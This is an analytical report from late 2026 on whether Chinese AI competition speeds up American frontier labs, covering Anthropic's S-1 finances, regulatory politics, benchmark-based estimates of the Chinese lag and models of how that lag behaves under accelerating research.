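The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but half-year figures usually are not. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the main figures, which are enough to calculate first-quarter revenue. The third-quarter figure comes from press reports and does not appear in the filing.

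| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| 2023 to 2025 combined | $5.0 billion | Annual accounts |
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Half-year accounts |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | Calculated from the half-year accounts |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Half-year accounts |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press reports |

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so it has published no comparable accounts. Any revenue figure for OpenAI is also unaudited, as far as the public can tell.

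Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which began two weeks before Moonshot launched K3. The timing fits Ball's argument, but there are other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's own models, several of which users disliked, and to strong competition from OpenAI and others. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. Anthropic still added about $5 billion in revenue in the third quarter, compared with nearly $7 billion in the second.

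Anthropic has also promised to spend far more on compute than it earns. Since late 2025, it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. Contracts that it is still planning or could cancel would nearly double that total. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes several agreements with SpaceXAI that Anthropic signed or amended between May and October 2026. Anthropic expects all the capacity to be ready in December, and the agreements will then cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

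The AI critic Gary Marcus responded to Kimi K3 by questioning $1 trillion of American AI investment when Chinese companies spend so much less (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Investment plans this large show that Chinese competition had not stopped the American expansion, though the leaders might have spent even more without it.

### Whether the leaders would have spent more

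Lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue. According to the research firm Morningstar, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Customers would have to use 34 times as much to spend the same amount. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said that even another 90% cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Costs can also fall along with prices. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the period covered by the filing.

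A lab's spending also depends only partly on its current revenue, because investors supply much of the money. thezvi reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The remaining money would cover less than a third of its firm commitments, so its spending depends heavily on how much revenue investors expect in the future. Chinese models could reduce spending by lowering those expectations, even before many customers leave.

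There is some evidence of this worry. NDTV reports that DeepSeek's release of R1 briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares. In October 2026, investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after it disclosed some of its finances. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) attributes the wider fall in share prices to debt, higher borrowing costs and doubts about whether data centres will pay for themselves. Investors could have had all these concerns without any Chinese competition.

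Cheap rivals can even give a lab a reason to spend more on developing new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its filing came from models less than six months old, partly because customers upgrade. But if open models match an older Claude model after several months, Anthropic can charge a high price only for newer models, so it has to keep paying to develop them.

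It is also unclear whether a loss of revenue at the leading labs would reduce total spending on data centres. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter in July defending open-weight models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* points out that the signatories gain when models become cheaper, because they sell chips, machines or software that people use with the models. Money could therefore move from the leading labs to companies that run open models. Total spending on chips might not fall, but the leading labs would have fewer chips for research.

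The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress. At that rate, if Chinese competition left a leading lab with 10% less compute, that would delay the lab by about two weeks. With 30% less, the delay would be about seven weeks. These percentages are invented, and the delay would not repeat every year unless the shortfall kept growing.

Customers' accounts could provide better evidence by showing whether companies that adopted Kimi spent less on Claude or used Kimi for additional work. It would also be evidence if a lab cancelled an optional compute contract soon after a Chinese release and gave that release as the reason. If the restrictions of autumn 2026 delay Chinese models well into 2027 and American prices stop falling, Chinese competition was probably holding prices down, though prices could also stop falling because American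 labs stopped undercutting one another.

### China as an argument against regulation

American officials have used Chinese models to argue against regulation since at least the release of DeepSeek-R1. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that R1 showed President Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1. The model can hardly have caused that decision, but Sacks used it as a justification afterwards.

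Sacks made a similar argument the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He objected to local bans on data centres and to a proposal for federal agencies to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes his post as a reply to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed giving the government power to block models that failed independent safety tests. When he wrote this, Sacks had left his White House job but still co-chaired the president's science and technology council.

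In September, Trump rejected calls from industry leaders to slow down. He said the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Sacks had been worried that China was close, but he also opposed tighter controls, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend much on how long the lag is.

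A short lag probably makes the argument more persuasive, but politicians and companies were already making it when Chinese labs were much further behind. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in late 2022 some experts still thought the US was at least three years ahead.

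In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should remove rules that might slow its AI developers, because getting ahead of its rivals matters more for security than any risk the rules would reduce. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress in 2025 that the US would otherwise lose the race to China. The House passed the ban, but it never became law.

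Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept strict content controls. He warns that the evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial because its internal debates are secret. If he is right, rivalry may speed up labs in both countries.

Anthropic warned about the same pressure in its May 2026 policy paper. It said that a "neck-and-neck race" could lead companies to release models faster without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic used this warning to argue for export controls, reasoning that a longer American lead would make it easier to be careful.

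The American government has sometimes put concern about a dangerous model ahead of competition with China. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported at the time that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Sacks objected that intervening departed from the president's strategy for winning the race.

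Avoiding regulation speeds up the leaders only if the rules would have slowed them down. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies instead, by reducing uncertainty. This may be true of reporting duties or liability rules, but it is harder to believe about Anthropic's proposal, which would let a government block a release and therefore delay it.

### Whether labs have changed their plans

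The most direct evidence that a Chinese model affected an American lab's schedule comes from OpenAI's response to R1. A week after DeepSeek released it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model on X and said his company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a few days later. But Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so it is hard to tell how much R1 sped up the launch, if at all.

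Moonshot, a Chinese lab, is a clearer example. After DeepSeek's R1 came out, Moonshot's Kimi app fell from third to seventh among Chinese AI apps by monthly users. News Anyway, citing VentureBeat, reports that Moonshot then turned sharply towards open models, beginning with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Competition from DeepSeek thus helped produce the open models that later worried American labs.

Several American companies released open products in the week of K3's launch, including Thinking Machines' Inkling and the software behind SpaceXAI's coding agent. Axios presented the releases as part of an American effort to fight back. They can't have been reactions to K3 itself, because Inkling at least must have taken months to train, but the earlier success of Chinese open models may have influenced them.

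Examples of American labs reacting to each other are easier to find. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 soon after Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times says the release was meant to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said American labs were on a "very rapid treadmill" of overtaking one another. Without any Chinese labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have strong reasons to hurry.

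If competition leads a company to release a finished model a month early, that doesn't advance the frontier, because the model already existed. The company does start earning money and learning from users a month sooner, which may help it develop the next model. Competition has a larger effect if it leads a lab to start a training run earlier or buy more chips, but companies rarely explain such decisions in public.

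### Who gains from the idea of a race

Companies that emphasise Chinese competition often want something from the government. Transformer describes how technology firms have used the race to argue for military contracts, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

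Lobbyists used the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

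Brockman also gave $26 million to a pro-Trump fund, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). When journalists asked him in July 2026 about a possible ban on Chinese models, he said "having more models is a good thing". Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

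Transformer also argues that American companies misunderstand what China is trying to do. China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government also hasn't pooled the country's compute into one large project. However, the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American rivals.

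Transformer has its own interests, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. A commercial motive also doesn't make a claim false. Even an exaggerated race can speed up development if executives and officials believe in it, as Transformer acknowledges when it warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Companies don't always defend the race. In September 2026, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Ball had complained in July that open models discouraged investment. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he now wrote that it was time to end the era of the "race" in AI development. Sacks called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals.

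### The probable net effect

Chinese competition probably speeds up the American leaders slightly overall. It has taken too little of their revenue to stop their very rapid growth, and long contracts and investors' money protect their compute spending for now. The pressure it puts on the labs themselves to move faster also seems modest, since they already compete with each other.

The effect on policy could be much larger. When few people were proposing strict limits on frontier development, there was little for fear of China to prevent. By September 2026, the heads of several leading labs were asking for a coordinated slowdown, and Trump cited competition with China as a reason to refuse. If that competition prevented rules that would have delayed the leading labs by two months a year, it would speed them up more than Chinese ideas, which might save them a few weeks a year.

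That estimate depends on what the US would have done without a Chinese rival, and there is very little evidence about this. Trump might have refused anyway, since two of his objections don't depend on how close Chinese labs are. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the warnings about AI "a hoax" and said that regulation could bankrupt the companies asking for it.

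## How many months behind the Chinese labs are

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six weeks to nine months behind the best American ones. Other estimates express the gap as a percentage, sometimes as low as 3%. Many of these figures are compatible, because they come from different tests or describe the same gap in different units.

### Reading a lag from test scores

We measure a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first matched or beat its score. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and it scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first American model to beat that score in Epoch AI's data was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind.

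In early November 2025 the best American models scored about 150. The Chinese model trailed them by 5 points, or 3%, which amounted to a lag of seven months.

The percentage means very little because the index has no natural zero. Its designers set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If they had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Kimi K2 Thinking would have been 10% behind, but its lag would still have been nearly seven months.

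Uncertainty in a model's score makes its lag uncertain too. The confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking's score runs from 142.8 to 147.0. If the true score were 147.0, the first American model to match it would be xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and the lag would be only four months.

A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so the lag has to be estimated. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to measure the time since the release of the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model, which gives a lower and an upper estimate. The other is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines.

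All of these methods are backward-looking. The forward-looking lag, which is the time a Chinese lab will need to match today's best American model, can be longer if the Americans have just made a big advance. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, although the backward-looking trend lines were only six months apart. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and tells its audience to expect Chinese models to match today's best American capabilities in about six months. That forecast holds only if both countries keep improving at the same rate.

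### Converting points into months

The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. This gives a rough conversion:

lag in months ≈ gap in ECI points ÷ 1.25

A gap of 9 points therefore corresponds to a lag of about seven months. The conversion worked well on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 154. Kimi K2 Thinking was then 9 points behind, and o3 had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score seven months earlier.

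Twelve days earlier, the same formula would have converted the 5-point gap to a lag of four months, when the actual lag was already nearly seven. American scores had risen by only 3 or 4 points in the six months after o3. Gemini 3 Pro then added almost 4 more in a day, which nearly doubled the gap, although the lag had grown by only twelve days.

The estimated lag also depends on the assumed rate of progress. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 18 points a year, or by 25 if Mythos Preview is included. A 9-point gap would be six months at the first rate and a little over four at the second.

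The formula's error can be large. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026, but the formula would convert 8 points into more than six months. When the date on which the leader reached a score is known, using that date is better than converting points to months.

### What government testers found

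The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

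CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

V4's capability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. V4 and Opus 4.6 scored about the same on some public tests, such as GPQA's science questions (90% and 91%). But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

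CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI is part of the American government and so isn't neutral. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked that it was running DeepSeek's model properly by reproducing the GPQA score DeepSeek had reported.

The next Chinese model that CAISI tested did better. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 from February, so the lag was about four months.

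Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got similar results for cyber capabilities in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps in a row, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from these results.

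UK AISI had given similar ranges before. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag of open models at four to eight months, using outside data. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In late November, Ahmed described this lag as a "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the estimate covers only cyber capabilities. It does not update Epoch AI's general estimate, which is an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

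### Percentages from Stanford and Bloomberg

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports two gaps that sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) gives Bloomberg's intermediate figures of 9% in May and 6% in June.

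CAISI found an eight-month lag only weeks after Stanford reported a 2.7% gap, and both could be correct. The percentage gap depends heavily on the test, even within CAISI's own results. DeepSeek V4 averaged 96% on three maths tests and GPT-5.5 averaged 98%, so V4's score was 2% lower. On PortBench, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so V4's score was 44% lower.

A percentage gap can also shrink without any catching up. If both countries' models get nearly every question right, their scores will be nearly the same even if one country's models are much better at harder problems. A fall in the gap from 15% to 3% probably reflects some progress by Chinese labs, but we can't convert it into months without knowing when American models first reached the Chinese score.

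Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% better than GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmarks, but that a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 was only four months old.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says that China was two or three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two or three months behind. He gives no method for either figure.

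### The estimate of up to nine months

Ahmed's figure of up to nine months in November 2026 is partly a projection, and nobody had measured a nine-month lag at that point. He starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months if the crackdown on distillation slows Chinese development further. He doesn't say who made the estimate or how.

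The main estimates are:

| Date | Models | Estimate | Method and scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | ECI, general capability | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% | Stanford AI Index | China Daily |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them held out | CAISI |
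| Mid-2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average, 8 points | ECI, general capability | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months, 17% | Average of benchmarks | Hindustan Times |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Public and private tests | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | Cyber only | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 |
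| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | Preliminary ECI score | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3–6 months | Mozilla's estimate | Ahmed |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | ECI for cyber only | Barry |
| October 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence | China Daily |
| Late November 2026 | Chinese models | Up to 9 months | Partly a projection | Ahmed |

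### Kimi K3 from July to November 2026

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Axios's main evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to NDTV, it was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In Arena's broader text ranking, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8.

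Kimi K3 also did well in Moonshot's own results, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions. None tested cyber capabilities, biology or working with very long texts.

The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index. It scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes from those two ages.

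scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 used early results and is not part of Epoch AI, so the score could be off by a few points (the 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2). The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well, while the ECI gives more weight to how hard each benchmark is. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

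A week after Kimi K3's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code they liked, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

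By mid-September, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. When Kimi K3 launched, Axios had warned that new American models might restore some of the American lead.

A ranking exaggerates changes like this because it ignores how close the scores are. In August, Kimi K3 had 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 61 and Claude Opus 5 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When the leading models are a few points apart, a handful of new releases can push a model down six places. The change was smaller when measured in months. China's best score on the index had not risen by August, when GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3. If that score still had not risen by mid-September, the Chinese lag grew by about two months simply because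 that much time had passed since the launch.

The lag is therefore shortest on the day a new Chinese model is released. It then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model does better, so estimates made at a launch tend to be lower than the average over a year.

By late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on the index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. Ahmed reports that the ability of American models jumped and that the tests making up the index recently changed. The new tests must explain some of the difference from earlier scores, since a newer Kimi model is unlikely to be 13 points worse than the old one. We would need older American models' scores on the new version of the index to convert the 18-point gap into a lag in months.

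### Tuning to benchmarks

Labs can raise their scores by training on material that resembles well-known tests. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions labs can't see. As Hindustan Times reports, he found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be tailoring their training to the public tests without meaning to.

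American labs also tune their models to benchmarks. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert calls subtle tuning the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for the tests they are behind on. Tuning shortens the measured lag only if Chinese labs do more of it than American ones. Ihle's results and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 suggest that they do. Lambert also thinks GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than the leading American models, even though its published scores are genuine.

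Testers can also make a model look worse than it is. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI did not use a prompt Z.ai had written for the purpose. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because the institute did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

### Unreleased American models

Public release dates understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch on 7 April. The ChinaTalk article on drafting adds two months to the lag to account for such delays. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add another month, and suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close to the American models partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best ones.

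Chinese labs may also delay releases. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. If both sides kept their models private for six weeks, the lag would not change. The correction should therefore cover only the extra time American labs wait, which nobody outside the companies can measure reliably.

### Uneven gaps and changing tests

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. Exame reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of using a computer's command line, compared with 85 for Opus 4.8. On long programming tasks, it scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but was well behind the frontier on cyber attacks. A model that is six months behind overall can be almost level with the frontier in one field and much more than six months behind in another.

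These differences can also change quickly. Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's figures for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder command-line test. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, up from 4.6% for its predecessor, while Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7%.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against judging models from every period by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. Old tests become too easy for new models, and old models get almost nothing right on new tests. But replacing the tests makes it harder to compare scores over time. Even between June and August, GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index moved from 51, reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, to 53, implied by the August figures. The ECI and CAISI's method reduce this problem by estimating how difficult each test is, so they can compare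 models that took different tests.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Several estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. They therefore count American open-weight models like Inkling as followers and leave out closed Chinese models like Qwen4-Max.

In 2026 the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag were still closely related, because the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese and the best closed ones were American. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, the Chinese lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag, and it may be shorter if a Chinese lab has a better closed model. Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models since January 2026 therefore suggests that the Chinese lag on the ECI was also about four months or less. Its seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, when the lag was sometimes much longer.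 Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 alone topped the index for about a year after March 2023.

Lag estimates based on open-weight models will become less useful if more Chinese labs follow Alibaba in withholding the weights of their best models. The lag of open-weight models could then grow while the lag of Chinese labs stayed the same.

### The likely range

Evidence from 2026 supports a lag of about four to eight months in general capability for released models. The lower figure comes from the ECI and the upper one from CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4. About six months seems most likely, because it is in the middle of that range and matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. But eight of the nine benchmarks CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 were public, so tuning to them may have made the lag look shorter than it was. The estimate of six weeks for Kimi K3 relies too heavily on the kinds of task that Chinese models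 do best.

If the frontier includes unreleased models, the lag is probably a month or two longer. It may also have grown since the autumn 2026 restrictions, but by early December nobody had published an estimate of how many months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.4 was.

The most useful new measurement would be when each American lab first had a model, released or not, that reached a given score on a private test. CAISI or UK AISI could run the same test on each leading Chinese model when it comes out and on American models as soon as they finish training. The American labs would have to reveal only the scores and the dates.

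## What a lag of months becomes if progress accelerates

A lag of about six months has meant a fairly modest capability gap so far, because frontier models have improved at a roughly steady rate. If automated research speeds up the leaders, a follower that stays six months behind will face a wider capability gap. To keep the gap the same, it would have to shorten its lag.

### The same lag at a higher speed

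The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a lag of seven months (Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023) corresponds to a gap of 8.75 points. If the pace rose fourfold, to 60 points a year, a seven-month lag would correspond to a gap of 35 points, and a gap of 8.75 points would correspond to a lag of 1.75 months.

| Pace of the frontier | Gap if the lag stays at 7 months | Lag if the gap stays at 8.75 points |
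|---|---:|---:|
| 15 points a year | 8.75 points | 7 months |
| 30 points a year | 17.5 points | 3.5 months |
| 60 points a year | 35 points | 1.75 months |

The middle row shows what would happen if the whole frontier sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic has. GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a gap of 35 points would be almost twice as large.

If progress became four times as fast, Chinese labs could cut their lag from seven months to under two while their models remained as far below the leader's as before. A reported lag of seven months could then mean a gap four times as wide as it does now.

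### A research speed that keeps doubling

Research would probably speed up gradually instead of jumping to a new rate. Suppose the leader's research speed starts doubling every four months at month 0, and the follower goes through the same stages six months later. At month 0, the follower is behind by six months of progress at the leader's old speed.

At month *t*, the leader works at 2^(*t*/4) times its old speed. Adding up its progress since month 0 gives:

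progress by month *t* = (4 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/4) − 1)

The first term is about 5.77. The follower is always where the leader was six months earlier, so from month 6 onwards:

gap = 5.77 × (2^(*t*/4) − 2^((*t* − 6)/4))

With a constant six-month lag, the gap grows from about 10.5 months of progress at the old pace in month 6 to 30 in month 12 and 84 in month 18. Readers can test other assumptions by replacing the 4s, including the 4 used to calculate 5.77, with a different doubling time and the 6 with a different lag. If research speed doubled only once a year, the gap in month 12 would be about 10 months of progress at the old pace instead of 30.

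These numbers are invented, and a doubling every four months is much faster than anyone has measured. METR's central estimate for Anthropic amounts to a single doubling by October 2026.

The follower might also speed up in a different way. The next table shows where it would be at month 12 under four assumptions if it started six months behind.

| How the follower moves after month 0 | Gap at month 12, in months of old progress | Lag at month 12 |
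|---|---:|---:|
| On the leader's curve, six months later | 30 | 6 months |
| At the leader's current speed | 6 | 0.8 months |
| At half the leader's current speed | 26 | 4.8 months |
| At the old speed, without accelerating | 34 | 7.9 months |

The usual measure of lag, how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, would barely show that a follower was falling behind an accelerating leader. After a year, a follower that doesn't speed up at all is still less than eight months behind by this measure. But at its old speed, it would need another 34 months to reach the level the leader has by then.

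With a follower at half the leader's speed, the lag first rises to about seven months and then falls below five, while the gap grows all year. This happens because a follower only has to pass through each level of capability as fast as the leader once did to keep its lag steady. It doesn't have to match the leader's current speed:

monthly change in lag = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at that level)

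### Which quantity would stay fixed

A lab that copies the leader tends to stay about the same length of time behind, because it has to learn of a new method, work out how to use it and train its own model, and each step takes time. Epoch AI describes open models as having trailed the frontier by a "constant-ish lag".

AI could speed up copying too. Suppose a six-month lag consists of three months to understand a method and three to train a model with it. If AI makes the first part four times as fast but training takes as long as before, the lag falls to 3.75 months. With the frontier moving at 5 index points a month, the gap would be almost 19 points. That is more than the 7.5 points at the old pace, but less than the 30 points it would be if the lag had stayed at six months.

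A follower also can't copy a model's answers until it has access to the model. If a leader keeps a new model internal for two months, progress over that time is 2.5 points at the old pace and 10 points at four times that pace. Leaders would have more reason to wait if the model was more useful to them for research than as a product.

A shortage of compute slows the follower at every stage. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap between the US and China has been roughly stable, and that this explains why the capability gap has not changed much. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and could widen, since American labs will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. It quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, who said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

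Even a large compute disadvantage need not make the lag grow forever. If the leader's speed keeps doubling and the follower always works at a fixed fraction of it, the lag eventually settles at:

steady lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's speed ÷ follower's speed)

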